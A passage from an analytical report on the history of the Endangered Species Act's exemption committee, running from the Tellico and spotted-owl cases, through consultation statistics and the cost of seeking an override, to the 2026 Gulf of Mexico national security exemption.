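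Schultze also remarked that even if one counted only the cost of finishing the dam, "it doesn't pay." That conclusion, which makes Tellico look like an obvious folly, depends on how the land is priced. If the staff had used 6⅝ percent for the land as well, the land's cost would have fallen to about $2.76 million a year and the reservoir would have come out about $0.55 million ahead. TVA counted the land as money already spent, and the Interior Department's wildlife officials charged about $2 million a year at most. By either method the dam was worth finishing. But the refusal did not depend on the price of the land, which is the same under both plans. On the staff's other figures, the reservoir's lead over the other plan is about half a million dollars whatever the rate, a thin margin to call clear.

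The dam was nearly complete, but that also mattered less than it seemed to. TVA had spent $103 million by February 1977, of which only $22.5 million went into the dams. About $61 million went on land, roads, bridges and utilities, much of which would be useful even without a reservoir.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Interior Secretary Cecil Andrus, who chaired the committee, regretted that the fish would be credited with halting a dam he considered "ill-conceived and uneconomical" from the start. *The 1978 Amendments to the Endangered Species Act* likewise concluded that the decision depended more on economics than on the fish. This fits Schultze's list of what the river plan would save, which mentioned archaeological sites and scenery but not the fish. But the fish also mattered, because it determined which alternatives the committee could consider. For instance, TVA had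 looked at keeping the dam only for flood control, and the staff ruled this out partly because the structure would stop young darters from swimming upstream to spawn.

The conflict over the fish also led to a much more demanding comparison of the dam with its alternatives than TVA had made before. When TVA proposed the project in 1963, it compared the dam with no other use of the valley. In 1972 it considered six alternatives and estimated that none would yield even half of the dam's net benefits. In 1979 the committee's staff found the river plan roughly equal to the reservoir.

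Des Rosiers takes the refusal as evidence that the committee had the courage to apply the law as written, since it could easily have rubber-stamped the dam, or done nothing and let the automatic exemption take effect. But the six federal members worked for President Carter, who had asked them to be "exceedingly cautious" about granting exemptions. Defying Tennessee's delegation in Congress took some courage, but they did not have to defy the President.

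### The Oregon timber sales

The northern spotted owl depends on old-growth forest, which also contains some of the most valuable timber in the Pacific Northwest. The government listed the owl as threatened in June 1990. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages large areas of this forest in Oregon, then sent its timber sales for fiscal year 1991 to the Fish and Wildlife Service for consultation. The service found that 52 of the sales, about a third, would jeopardize the owl. In September 1991 the BLM asked the committee to exempt 44 of the 52.

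The BLM and the Fish and Wildlife Service both belong to the Interior Department, so one part of the department was seeking to override another. Manuel Lujan, the Secretary of the Interior, accepted the application in October, was responsible for the report on it, and chaired the committee that voted. He was not neutral, since in June 1990 he and the Secretary of Agriculture had said that the administration would ask Congress to broaden the committee's mandate to deal with cases like the spotted owl.

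The State Department certified that the sales would break no treaty. An administrative law judge took evidence for most of January 1992, and the Fish and Wildlife Service designated the owl's critical habitat during that time. Public hearings followed in February. The report reached the committee on 15 April, nearly six months after Lujan had accepted the application. The law normally allows 140 days. The committee met on 14 May, one day before its deadline.

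The members did not decide on the 44 sales as a package. They applied the criteria one at a time, and a sale that failed any of them dropped out, as NRDC recounts from the published decision. On Lujan's proposal they removed 31:

| Reason for removal | Sales |
|---|---|
| A reasonable and prudent alternative existed | 11 |
| The sale lay in critical habitat or in a conservation area under the owl's recovery plan | 12 |
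| The sale was not regionally significant | 8 |

The first and third reasons come directly from the statute, but the second does not, because the committee can exempt projects in critical habitat. The members presumably thought those 12 sales failed the comparison of benefits or were not in the public interest.

How an applicant divides its request can affect the result, as the Congressional Research Service (2003) noted in an earlier report on the Act. A whole year's timber program is plainly significant to a region, even though a single sale may not be. If the BLM had requested one exemption for the whole program, the eight minor sales would probably not have failed for lack of significance. But the 11 sales with workable alternatives might then have led the Committee to reject the other 33 as well.

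That left 13 sales. The head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration proposed stronger measures to limit the harm, which the BLM would pay for, and the committee accepted them. It then granted the exemption by five votes to two, with the head of the Environmental Protection Agency and Oregon's representative voting against.

Environmental groups sued that same month, arguing among other things that politics rather than science had decided the matter. They cited press reports, based on anonymous administration sources, that the White House had summoned at least three members and pressed them to vote for the exemption. Nobody has established whether this happened. A federal appeals court ruled in 1993 that the law forbade such contacts and ordered a hearing into the allegations, but the case ended before the hearing took place. The allegation was serious because the exemption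 had passed with exactly the five votes it needed, so changing even one member's vote would have decided the outcome.

The case ended because the BLM withdrew its request in April 1993, three months after President Bill Clinton took office. Lawsuits under other environmental laws also put the 13 sales in doubt. The BLM later dropped the sales from its timber program, so it seems that nobody cut any trees under the 1992 exemption.

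Neither dam exists because of the committee. The power companies built Grayrocks, but it would have become exempt on 8 February 1979 even if the committee had never met. TVA closed the gates at Tellico in November 1979 because Congress had overruled the committee. Before 2026, therefore, no project that the wildlife agencies considered incompatible with a species' survival went ahead on the committee's authority.

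### The three applications that lapsed

The Pittston Company wanted to build a $700 million oil refinery and tanker port at Eastport, Maine. The Environmental Protection Agency denied the company a discharge permit in January 1979, after the Fish and Wildlife Service had found that the refinery would jeopardize bald eagles. Pittston applied for an exemption on 26 January, three days after the committee's votes on the two dams.

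Pittston mainly argued that the refinery would not jeopardize the eagles. Winning that argument would have disqualified it from an exemption, because the rules at the time required a review board to confirm first that the conflict was irresolvable. The company wanted somewhere to dispute the biology. It had not been entitled to take part in the consultation, which was between the two agencies, and a favorable finding from the board might have helped it challenge the permit refusal elsewhere.

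Pittston was also appealing against the refusal within the Environmental Protection Agency. It felt it had to pursue the appeal and the exemption at the same time, because the law gave it only 90 days after the refusal to apply for an exemption. The parties suspended the exemption process to look for a compromise but failed to find one. Environmental groups then sued, and a court held that the exemption process could not begin until the appeal was over. Pittston seems to have given up in 1982, the same year Congress clarified that a company must finish its appeal before it applies for an exemption.

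The second application reached preparations for a hearing. The Consolidated Grain and Barge Company wanted to build a dock on the Ohio River at Mound City, Illinois, in the habitat of an endangered mussel. The site's owner at first agreed to pay for the application, but the company would not commit similar funds. The Secretary of the Interior found that the application met the threshold test and set a hearing for 28 January 1986. The company sent nobody to the administrative law judge's preliminary conference on 8 January. A lawyer from the firm representing the landowner attended, but he knew little about the case and had no witnesses to call. He asked for another week, and the applicant withdrew before the hearing.

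The third application came in July 1986, when a consulting engineer for the Suwannee River Authority in Florida applied for an exemption to dredge a channel used by manatees. He apparently was not authorized to do so. Two weeks later the authority's board disowned the application and asked to withdraw it. The engineer wrote back on his own stationery, asking for it to continue, but the withdrawal stood.

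### How the parts of the procedure performed

The required findings influenced the outcomes most. Tellico was slightly ahead in measured dollars, but it lost because the committee had to consider alternatives and find that the project's benefits "clearly" outweighed theirs. In Oregon, the committee used the criteria to reject 70 percent of the sales that the BLM had asked for, and it gave a reason for each. But findings constrain only members who are willing to apply them. At Grayrocks everyone wanted the exemption, so the members found that no alternative existed when their own staff had just described one. The criteria may also have mattered less in Oregon than they appear to, because Lujan proposed the 31 removals himself and may have been trimming the request until it could attract five votes.

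There is less evidence about the trial-like hearing, because the committee has decided only one case after holding one. The two dams each had one day of public hearings, and staff tested the numbers for Tellico in their report. The prospect of a hearing did reveal that the barge dock's backers had no evidence to support their application.

The conditions attached to exemptions worked well at Grayrocks, where those paying had already agreed to the price. The Oregon conditions were never tested because the sales didn't go ahead.

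The vote deserves the least confidence. Each of the three decisions matched what the President at the time appeared to want, which was caution under Carter and timber sales under George H. W. Bush. That doesn't prove that the members took instructions. Two of the seven voted against the exemption in 1992, including one whom the President could dismiss. But blocking it would have taken a third dissenter, and none of the committee's decisions before 2026 shows that five votes were hard to get when the White House wanted them.

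## Why so few exemptions were sought or granted

There were only six attempts to get an exemption in 47 years. The expense, the hearing and the need for five votes may have deterred agencies and companies that wanted one. Or hardly any projects may have needed an exemption, because consultation had already settled the conflict. Anyone thinking of copying the committee needs to know which explanation is right. If the procedure deterred applicants, a similar one might also limit requests under another rule. But if consultation was the reason, a committee without a similar process before it might receive many requests.

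### How consultations end

The most thorough study of the Fish and Wildlife Service's consultations is *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision* (2015). Malcom and Li, who worked for the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, analyzed all 88,290 consultations recorded by the service from January 2008 to April 2015. *Testimony of Ya-Wei Li* (2017) later summarized the results for a House subcommittee. About 92 percent of the consultations ended informally, typically within two weeks. The other 6,829 became formal, and only two of those ended in a finding of jeopardy. One concerned the Forest Service's use of fire retardant in national forests, which the Fish and Wildlife Service cleared after a revision. The other concerned a water project in California's Central Valley that threatened a fish called the delta smelt. That project could go ahead with reasonable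 and prudent alternatives. The no-jeopardy rule therefore stopped none of the 88,290 projects.

This result suited Defenders of Wildlife, which was fighting efforts in Congress to weaken the Act. The group's president at the time counted 88 such efforts in 2015 alone (Clark 2016). But the data came from government records, and older counts also show very few blocked projects.

Consultations produced many more findings of jeopardy than blocked projects. Clark cites a count of 10,762 consultations from 1979 to 1981, of which 173 found jeopardy and two led to a project's cancellation or withdrawal. For 1987 to 1991, Li cites a study of 73,560 consultations, with 350 findings of jeopardy and 18 blocked projects. For what seems to be the same five years, Houck's *Reflections on the Endangered Species Act* reports nearly 100,000 consultations, 2,719 of them formal, with 352 findings of jeopardy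 and 54 terminated projects. Houck also writes that 0.054 percent of consultations led to jeopardy opinions, but that is the share that led to terminated projects. The share with jeopardy opinions was about 0.35 percent.

The General Accounting Office's *Endangered Species Act* (1992), which covers the same period, reported that almost 90 percent of consultations found no jeopardy. It was probably counting only formal consultations, which would explain why its figure seems to imply a much higher rate of jeopardy than Houck's do. Of Houck's formal consultations, 87 percent found no jeopardy.

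*Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (Evans, Malcom and Li, 2019) examines the 24,893 consultations that the National Marine Fisheries Service recorded from 2000 to mid-2017. Of the 4,934 formal consultations, 72 ended in a jeopardy finding, and all of those projects could proceed by adopting alternatives.

*Critical Habitat and the Challenge of Regulating Small Harms* (Owen 2012) is hard to reconcile with the other studies. Owen built a database of more than 4,000 biological opinions. By Li's account, they concerned fish, came from both wildlife agencies between 2005 and 2009, and found jeopardy 7.2 percent of the time. That would be about 290 jeopardy opinions in five years, four times the marine agency's 72 in seventeen years. The studies may have used different units. The marine agency's 72 consultations contained 641 separate findings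 of jeopardy, because one project can threaten many species.

Newer figures cover the consultation workload but not the outcomes. The U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service's *Review of the ESA Interagency Section 7 Consultation Process* (2023) reports about 1,000 formal and 11,000 informal consultations a year, about the same pace as in Malcom and Li's data. The service's *Consultations with Federal Agencies* (2025) gives a much larger number, nearly 147,000 "occasions" on which the service assisted agencies in fiscal year 2024. That number isn't comparable with the older counts, because most of the occasions were requests for a list of local species, technical help or informal consultations, and an online tool streamlined more than 142,000 of them. The service calls findings of jeopardy "rare" but doesn't count them.

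All these studies measure how often the rule stopped a project, not how much expense or delay it caused the projects that went ahead. A letter to the journal that published Malcom and Li made this objection in its title, *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations reveals nothing regarding their economic impacts*. The recorded durations are also incomplete. By Li's account, they start only once an agency has given the service enough information to begin. *Protecting Species or Hindering Energy Development* (Taylor, Webb and Puig-Williams, 2016) cites agency staff who said that talks before a consultation can last 18 months or more and generally go unrecorded. The median of 62 days that Malcom and Li report for formal consultations therefore leaves out some of the waiting, and perhaps most of it for a complicated project, though the count of blocked projects is unaffected.

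### The number of exemptions as a product

A project has to pass through several stages before it gets an exemption, so the expected number of exemptions *E* is a product:

*E* = *N* × *j* × *a* × *q* × *g*

Here *N* is the number of consultations, *j* the share that end in a jeopardy finding, *a* the share of those with no workable alternative, *q* the share of those whose backers apply for an exemption, and *g* the share of applications that the committee grants. The studies don't measure *a* directly, but the number of blocked projects is a reasonable stand-in.

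| Agency and period | Consultations | Jeopardy found | Projects blocked | Applications | Exemptions granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 1979–81 | 10,762 | 173 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 1987–91 | 73,560 | 350 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 2008–15 | 88,290 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| National Marine Fisheries Service, 2000–17 | 24,893 | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

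The last two columns leave out the Grayrocks and Tellico dams, which Congress sent to the committee without an application. The one application in 1979–81 was for the Pittston refinery, and the one in 1987–91 was for the Oregon timber sales. The timber application covered 44 sales, more than all the blocked projects in its row, so the columns evidently don't count in the same units. Treating it as a single request that the committee granted in part, the product for 1987–91 is:

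73,560 × 0.0048 × 0.051 × 0.056 × 1 ≈ 1

Exemptions were rare mainly because only one consultation in 210 found jeopardy. Of the projects found to cause jeopardy, about one in 19 had no way to proceed without an exemption, and about one in 18 of those led to an application. The committee's vote eliminated no application entirely, although it did reject 31 of the 44 sales.

If the backers of every blocked project had applied and the committee had granted every request, there would have been 18 exemptions in those five years, or one for every 4,100 consultations. On Houck's figures there would have been 54, about one for every 1,800. Exemptions would still have been rare, so the main reason for their rarity is that few projects needed one. But 18 or 54 is many more than one, and something deterred the backers of nearly all the blocked projects from applying.

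Houck mentions that many of the terminated projects were permits for extra marinas in Florida waters used by manatees. The owner of a small marina would have had to pay lawyers and economists for a hearing and would probably have lost, because a few dozen more berths are hardly of regional significance. Giving up or building somewhere else would have been cheaper. In such cases the expense and the legal criteria both discourage an application, and the counts don't show how much each one mattered.

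From 2008 to 2015 there were only two findings of jeopardy, and both included a way for the project to proceed, so there was nobody for the exemption procedure to deter. One of the findings came from a California water dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service, there were proposals to seek an exemption in that dispute in the mid- and late 2000s, but nobody had applied by 2017.

The shares in the product aren't independent of the procedure. An agency that receives a jeopardy opinion compares the alternative on offer with its chances before the committee. If exemptions were quick and easy, some agencies would turn down alternatives they now accept. In 1987–91, 332 projects received a jeopardy finding but weren't blocked. If the backers of one in ten had sought an exemption instead, the committee would have received 33 more applications. The procedure can therefore deter agencies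 long before they think of applying, and this effect would appear in the table as a high rate of agreement in consultation. Des Rosiers argued similarly in 1991 against loosening the procedure, saying that it has to be rigorous for the Act to achieve its purpose.

This effect is probably modest. First, the alternatives are usually easy to live with. By regulation, they must fit the project's purpose (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and be economically and technologically feasible. Houck's examples include not dredging while eagles are nesting, speed limit signs in manatee waters, and a wider highway median so that wolves could pause while crossing. An applicant would have little reason to spend nine months before a committee to avoid measures like these. Second, the committee can't lawfully grant an exemption while a reasonable and prudent alternative exists, so most of those 33 extra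 applicants would probably have lost however easy it was to apply.

### Whether the wildlife agencies avoid finding jeopardy

The jeopardy rate is the smallest number in the product and the most doubtful. The Fish and Wildlife Service found jeopardy in 13 percent of formal consultations in Houck's data but in 0.03 percent in Malcom and Li's, a rate about 440 times lower. Two large groups of related projects inflated the earlier figure. Houck attributes 126 of the 352 jeopardy findings (36 percent) to them, while Li says 63 percent, so one of the two may have reported the remainder by mistake. Without Houck's 126 findings, the rate still fell by a factor of about 300.

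This troubled Clark, whose organization had just publicized the new figures as good news. She suggested that agencies might have become much better at planning, that the service might be too short of money and staff to give projects more than a cursory look, or that it might be discouraging its biologists from issuing jeopardy opinions to avoid a fight.

The main defense of the low number is that agencies now redesign projects early, and there is good evidence that they do. The U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service reports that many projects would have harmed listed species as first planned, and that agencies changed the designs during informal consultation. Li gives the example of the Army Corps of Engineers, which in 2013 drew up a plan to help three listed species on the lower Mississippi. Five months later it committed to the plan as part of a consultation on flood control and navigation, and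 the service concluded that there was no jeopardy. The rule works as intended in a case like this, because the agency avoids a jeopardy finding by removing the danger.

But Li doubted that redesign explained every case. Some of the projects in the data were highly controversial, and their sponsors cared mainly about getting them done. He worried that the service, facing budget cuts, a growing workload and political pressure, was approving projects that it should have altered further. Staffing figures give this worry some support. The U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service reported that its environmental review staff shrank by 20 percent between 2003 and 2022, while the number of listed species rose by 39 percent. It was asking Congress for money when it published those numbers, but they are easy enough to check.

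The marine agency, which applies the same rule, found jeopardy in 1.5 percent of its formal consultations, and Evans and colleagues detected no change in that rate over the 17 years. In 22 consultations it found jeopardy where the agency behind the project had expected no harm. If the Fish and Wildlife Service had found jeopardy at the marine agency's rate, it would have issued about 100 jeopardy opinions from 2008 to 2015 instead of two. The two agencies review different activities, and fisheries and pesticides, which account for many of the marine findings, may be more dangerous to the species concerned than a typical road or pipeline. That seems unlikely to explain a fiftyfold difference, but the totals are not enough to tell.

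A mistaken finding of no jeopardy has the same effect as an exemption, but without the hearing, the written findings or the payment for mitigation. If the service wrongly found no jeopardy in one in a thousand of its 6,829 formal consultations, that would be about seven hidden overrides in seven years, more than the committee has granted in its history.

Li took the small number of exemptions as a sign that agencies can nearly always settle their differences in consultation. That is a fair reading of the counts, but it also implies that the committee itself settled few of the conflicts, since hardly any reached it. The counts also don't show whether the agencies settled the conflicts in the species' favor. Checking that would require going back to projects that the service cleared and seeing how the species fared. In 2017, Li was still urging the service to build databases of monitoring reports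 and of the total harm it had permitted to each species, which GAO had recommended years before.

An AI release gate would have the same problem. If no developer ever asked for an override, it could be because developers were fixing their models before the test or because testers were passing models they should have failed.

### What a costly procedure filters out

Deterrence explains only part of the committee's record, but it would matter more under a rule that often blocked projects. In the simplest account, an official asks for an override when the official's own gain, *b*, is greater than the burden of asking, *c*, which includes money, delay, staff time and embarrassment.

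Economists and political scientists have studied how large *c* should be in trade agreements, many of which contain an escape clause that lets a government temporarily raise a tariff it has promised to keep low. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner (2001) modeled two governments that repeatedly set trade barriers. Each gains from keeping barriers low as long as the other does, but now and then a government comes under unexpected pressure at home to protect an industry. If the pressure is strong enough and there is no escape clause, the government breaks the agreement, and cooperation may collapse. An escape clause lets it raise the barrier for a while, accept a penalty that the two sides agreed in advance, and then return to the agreement.

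If the penalty for using the escape clause is too small, governments use it whenever an industry complains, and the agreement achieves little. If the penalty is too large, they hardly ever use the clause, and the agreement is again in danger of collapse. The best penalty lies in between, and Rosendorff and Milner also found that a clause with a penalty set at that level makes governments more willing to sign.

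A simplified numerical example shows why both extremes fail. Suppose a rule blocks 100 officials, whose gains from overriding it are spread evenly between 0 and 100. They can also persuade the legislature to change the rule, but doing so reduces their gain by 80.

| Cost of an override | Officials who seek an override | Officials who go to the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 |
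| 90 | 0 | 20 |

At a cost of 5, the rule barely constrains anyone. Raising the cost to 90 stops all use of the override but leads 20 officials to try to change the law, so the lack of overrides can be mistaken for success. The Endangered Species Act was in roughly that position in 1978, when it had no exemption and Congress was considering much broader ways to weaken it.

The trade model fits endangered species imperfectly. A tariff can be lowered once the pressure has passed, but an exemption is normally permanent, and so is an extinction. Each mistaken override therefore does more damage, which is a reason to make exemptions more burdensome to seek or to decide them more carefully. The model also doesn't include a committee that can refuse a request. When the committee refused to exempt Tellico Dam, the dam's supporters went to Congress, so making requests moderately burdensome doesn't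 protect a rule from people who ask and are refused.

A more basic problem with relying on cost is that it filters requests by how much the applicant stands to gain, which may have little to do with the public's interest. Three hypothetical governors each want an exemption. The public benefit in the table is the benefit minus the harm to the species, assuming that harm could be quantified.

| Project | Gain to the governor | Net public benefit |
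|---|---|---|
| Lakeside resort for a major donor | 30 | −120 |
| City reservoir | 25 | 40 |
| Flood wall for a small town | 4 | 60 |

Suppose first that every request succeeds. If applying is free, all three governors apply, and the public loses 20 overall. If applying costs 10, the flood wall drops out and the loss grows to 80. At 28, only the resort remains, and the loss is 120. Raising the cost increases the loss until the cost passes 30, when nobody applies. No cost would exclude the resort without also excluding both useful projects, because the resort's backer has the most to gain.

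If a hearing and required findings are added and get most cases right, a harmful project might have a 20 percent chance of approval and a useful one 90 percent. A governor who knows these odds multiplies the gain by the chance of approval, so applying is now worth only 6 to the resort's backer, 22.5 to the reservoir's and 3.6 to the flood wall's. At an application cost of 10, only the reservoir's governor applies, and the expected public benefit is 0.9 × 40, or 36. The cost now partly filters projects by merit, but only because the findings make harmful ones unlikely to be approved.

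The town still does not apply for an exemption for its flood wall. If the government paid most of a small applicant's expenses, the town would face a cost of 3 while the others still faced 10. The sponsors of the reservoir and the flood wall would then both apply, for an expected benefit of 90 before subtracting the cost of the hearings. The committee's procedure includes no such subsidy, which may be one reason the application for the Illinois barge dock never reached a hearing.

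All this depends on findings that a favored applicant can't buy or dictate. If the committee's members will approve the resort because the President wants it, the resort's chance of success is close to 1, and its governor is again comparing a gain of 30 with a cost of 10. The expense also deters some applicants more than others. A company pays for its application out of its own funds, while an agency head spends the agency's budget and personally risks mainly time and reputation, so much of the deterrent for officials has to come from publicity.

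### When publicity is a reward

Publicity deters an official only if the people whose opinions the official cares about dislike what they see. Let *r* be the value of the attention to the official, negative when it is embarrassing. The official applies when *b* + *r* is greater than *c*, so a large enough *r* can make an application worthwhile even if the project itself is worth very little.

An agency with a weak case, whose project threatens a popular species, probably has a negative *r*. It has to ask publicly for permission to risk an extinction, and opponents get to question its witnesses, so quietly accepting an alternative looks much better.

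The spotted owl dispute was different because many people in Oregon's timber towns blamed the owl for threatening their jobs, which gave politicians strong reason to be seen taking their side. In 1990 Senator Bob Packwood of Oregon proposed an amendment to convene the committee immediately on the owl, as des Rosiers records. Houck quotes President George H. W. Bush calling the Act "a sword aimed at the jobs, families and communities of entire regions." A public fight over an exemption was therefore at least partly an opportunity for his administration, which could gain credit with timber workers just by seeking one, whether or not anyone cut the trees.

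The value of the attention therefore depends on who is watching. It tends to be positive when the project's supporters live close together and vote based on the issue, while those who care about the species are scattered or already vote for the other party. An election can also change it, even if the law stays the same.

Some parts of a public procedure are risky even for an official who enjoys the attention. The official's witnesses face cross-examination, and written findings give opponents specific claims to attack in court. A press conference or a televised vote carries neither risk. If a government drops the hearing and the findings to shorten the procedure but keeps the public announcement, an official whose supporters dislike the rule gets credit for overriding it at very little risk.

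## The national security clause and its first use, in the Gulf of Mexico in 2026

Section 7(j) of the Endangered Species Act, the security clause, lets the government skip the parts of the exemption procedure that are risky for an applicant with a weak case. It is a single sentence, and nobody used it for 47 years. Four phrases in it matter most:

- "Notwithstanding any other provision of this chapter" means that the clause prevails over the rest of the Act wherever they conflict.
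- The committee "shall grant" the exemption. Its members still have to meet and vote, but they can't lawfully vote no.
- The exemption can cover "any agency action," so the action doesn't have to be military.
- The Secretary of Defense only has to find that the exemption is "necessary for reasons of national security." The Act doesn't define national security, and the clause requires no particular evidence.

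On the broadest reading, the clause removes the application, the threshold test, the hearing, the report, the required findings and the members' freedom to refuse. Kranz raises the possibility of a narrower reading, in which the government must still complete all the ordinary steps and only the result is fixed. Even with the result fixed, a hearing would test the Secretary's reasons in public and give the committee evidence for setting mitigation. Legal Planet's *The “God Squad” is Subject to a Lot of Limits* (2026) also suggests that the committee must still consider mitigation, and arguably needs a hearing to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) finds the wording unclear on whether the full process applies.

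The debates of 1978 only partly explain why Congress included the clause. Concern about urgent defense projects would justify a fast route for something like a missile range, but it doesn't explain why the final clause covers every kind of federal action and doesn't require urgency. Legal Planet's *Judicial Review of the Hegseth Gambit* (2026) argues that Congress is unlikely to have restrained the ordinary process so carefully and then given the government an unlimited way around it. But Congress knew how to limit such a power. In the same section of the Act, it confined the President's disaster exemption to repairing public facilities in an emergency, and it put no similar limits in the security clause.

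### The order to meet every quarter

President Donald Trump first tried to revive the ordinary route. On 20 January 2025, in an executive order declaring a national energy emergency, he told the committee to meet at least quarterly, review exemption requests quickly and identify how the Act was obstructing energy infrastructure. He gave similar instructions for timber projects that March. Under the quarterly schedule, the committee should have met about four times before March 2026. It didn't meet at all, according to Kranz, and it had no applications to consider.

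For 14 months agencies and companies knew the President wanted the committee to hear exemption requests, and nobody made one. That is useful evidence about why exemptions are rare. The expense may have deterred some, but an oil company with a blocked project worth billions of dollars could have afforded a hearing. It seems more likely that the no-jeopardy rule wasn't blocking anything the oil companies badly wanted to do.

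### The whale and the biological opinions

The rule was a problem in the Gulf mainly because of Rice's whale, which lives only there. The National Marine Fisheries Service estimated in 2022 that 51 remained. Vessel collisions are a significant threat to the species.

Consultation at first worked in its usual way. In May 2025 the service issued a biological opinion on the whole federal offshore oil and gas program in the Gulf, which covers about 95 million acres and everything from selling leases to dismantling old platforms. The service concluded that vessel strikes linked to the program were likely to jeopardize the whale, and it offered a reasonable and prudent alternative, a set of steps for avoiding strikes. The Congressional Research Service reported in May 2026 that companies had so far followed the alternative and the other protective measures.

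Environmental groups had sued over the previous opinion, from 2020, and in August 2024 a federal court in Maryland held that it underestimated the risks to protected species. The court decided that precedent required it to void the opinion but delayed the ruling's effect until 21 May 2025. The service issued the new opinion one day before that deadline, so there was no gap between the two.

Two lawsuits challenged the new opinion within hours. Environmental groups returned to the Maryland court because they thought the opinion was too weak. In the other, a federal court in Louisiana ruled on 23 January 2026 that parts of the opinion protected the whale too much, and sent it back to the service for correction but left it in force. A separate lawsuit challenged the Fish and Wildlife Service's opinion, which had found no jeopardy to the species that agency is responsible for, such as manatees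 and nesting sea turtles.

### Nine weeks from email to exemption

On 26 January 2026, three days after the Louisiana ruling, the Interior Department emailed the Defense Department about the litigation. Interior had a direct stake because two of its bureaus, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, regulate offshore drilling and need valid biological opinions to approve it. Over the next seven weeks, Defense Department staff gathered information from those bureaus, the wildlife agencies, the Energy Department and the military's fuel suppliers.

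On 13 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a finding that national security required an exemption for all oil and gas activities in the program. He asked Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who chairs the committee, to call a meeting "as soon as practicable." The same day, a bureau in Burgum's department told BP it had approved the company's plan for new deepwater wells in the Gulf, subject to the protections in the 2025 opinion. BP has said it didn't apply for an exemption for the project.

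Interior announced the meeting on 16 March in a notice that did not name an applicant, a species or a specific project, or mention national security. The public did not learn that the government meant to use the security clause until 25 March, from a court filing in a lawsuit over the meeting. The notices that Interior published before the Oregon timber vote in 1992, which Kranz lists, described what the agency wanted and which species was at risk, and gave the hearing dates and instructions for getting copies of the application and the report.

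The committee met on 31 March for about 15 minutes. Hegseth sat beside Burgum as a "guest" (Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp, 2026, *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections*). He told the members that Iran's recent blocking of the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's crude oil flows, showed why the United States needed its own supply (Greene, 2026, *Meet the 'God Squad,' the Powerful Endangered Species Panel*). All six federal officials voted for the exemption and said that the law gave them no choice.

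The public could watch the meeting online but couldn't attend. According to Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Says Iran, Russia Risks Justify Gulf Species Exemption* (2026), the Defense Department released its supporting documents that same day. That left no time to examine them before the vote.

The meeting also had no member from a state. NRDC's *The God Squad from Hell* argues that the committee may therefore have been incomplete, because the President must appoint at least one person from outside the federal government. The committee's order strengthens this objection. The members wrote that the activities take place partly in state waters and on state land when they explained which courts could hear a challenge, which suggests that some states were affected. But a seventh vote could not have changed the result.

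### Hegseth's reasoning

The finding sent to Interior by the Department of War (2026), the administration's second title for the Defense Department, has 103 numbered paragraphs. About 40 deal with what would happen if Gulf production stopped. Most of the rest cover the law, the history of the lawsuits and the other ways litigation might hold back drilling.

Hegseth started from the oil industry's legal position. Every federal approval for offshore drilling in the Gulf relies on the biological opinions and their incidental take statements, which protect agencies and companies from civil and criminal liability if their work harms listed animals. If a court voided them, Interior's two offshore bureaus would have to stop issuing approvals or review the effects on species case by case. Hegseth thought case-by-case review would be unmanageable because the bureaus handle about 6,000 applications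 a year. Companies already operating would have to shut down or risk prosecution.

He then described the effects of a shutdown. The Gulf's federal waters produce about two million barrels of oil a day, or 15 percent of US crude. Government analysts estimated that losing this oil would raise the world price of crude in 2027 by an average of 19 to 24 percent, and the American price of jet fuel by 28 to 37 percent. Russia and Iran would earn more from their exports. Seven refineries on the Gulf coast supply fuel that supports 85 military bases, and many of the region's refineries are built for the heavier oil from offshore.

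Hegseth also argued that the country could not easily replace the oil. He said Canada and Mexico could provide about 125,000 extra barrels a day, and the government's emergency reserve about 625,000 because of pipeline limits. He put the combined total at 625,000, less than a third of the loss. The two figures add up to 750,000, which is more than a third, unless the reserve figure already includes the imports. Either total would leave most of the lost oil unreplaced.

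Hegseth's case is weakest on the likelihood of a shutdown, which he never estimated. A shutdown would require a court to void the opinion and let its ruling take effect before the agencies had a replacement. Suppose the chance of the first was 30 percent and the chance of the second, given the first, was 10 percent. The chance of a shutdown would then be 3 percent. A 3 percent risk of losing two million barrels a day might still be worth some effort to avoid, but it is a much weaker reason for a permanent exemption than the price forecasts alone suggest. Those forecasts also assume a long interruption, and Hegseth acknowledged in a footnote that a short one would raise prices less.

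Hegseth answered this kind of objection by saying that he could remove a threat to national security "rather than waiting to see if it materializes." His argument has some merit, since the no-jeopardy rule also stops projects because of a forecast, and a Defense Secretary who waited until the oil had stopped flowing would have acted too late. But under the Act, the wildlife agency must determine whether a project is *likely* to jeopardize a species and explain its answer. Hegseth treated a shutdown as serious enough to act on without saying how likely it was.

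Hegseth gave two further grounds besides a shutdown and said that each was sufficient by itself. One was that courts might impose milder remedies, such as ordering the agencies to redo an opinion, which would take staff away from approving permits and could lead to tighter limits on drilling. The other was that the lawsuits created uncertainty, which was beginning to discourage investment. These grounds go much further than the risk of a shutdown, because Hegseth counted even a court order for stronger protection of a whale as a threat to national security, though such an order would enforce the Act as Congress wrote it.

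### What the critics answered

The most direct answer was that the Gulf was still producing about two million barrels a day, on Hegseth's own figures, with the whale protections in force. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts* (2026) adds that no court appeared about to void the opinion, and that judges can already consider how disruptive a ruling would be when choosing a remedy. The Maryland court's delay in 2024 and 2025 supports this point, since it gave the service enough time to finish a new opinion.

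Hegseth had a partial reply. The Maryland court had said that precedent bound it to void the 2020 opinion in full, and the challenge to the new opinion was before the same court, which might have been less patient a second time. The agencies also faced one court that found the protections too strong and another that might find them too weak, so they could have received conflicting orders. These are good reasons to think the legal problem was real, but weaker evidence that exempting the whole program from the Act was the only solution.

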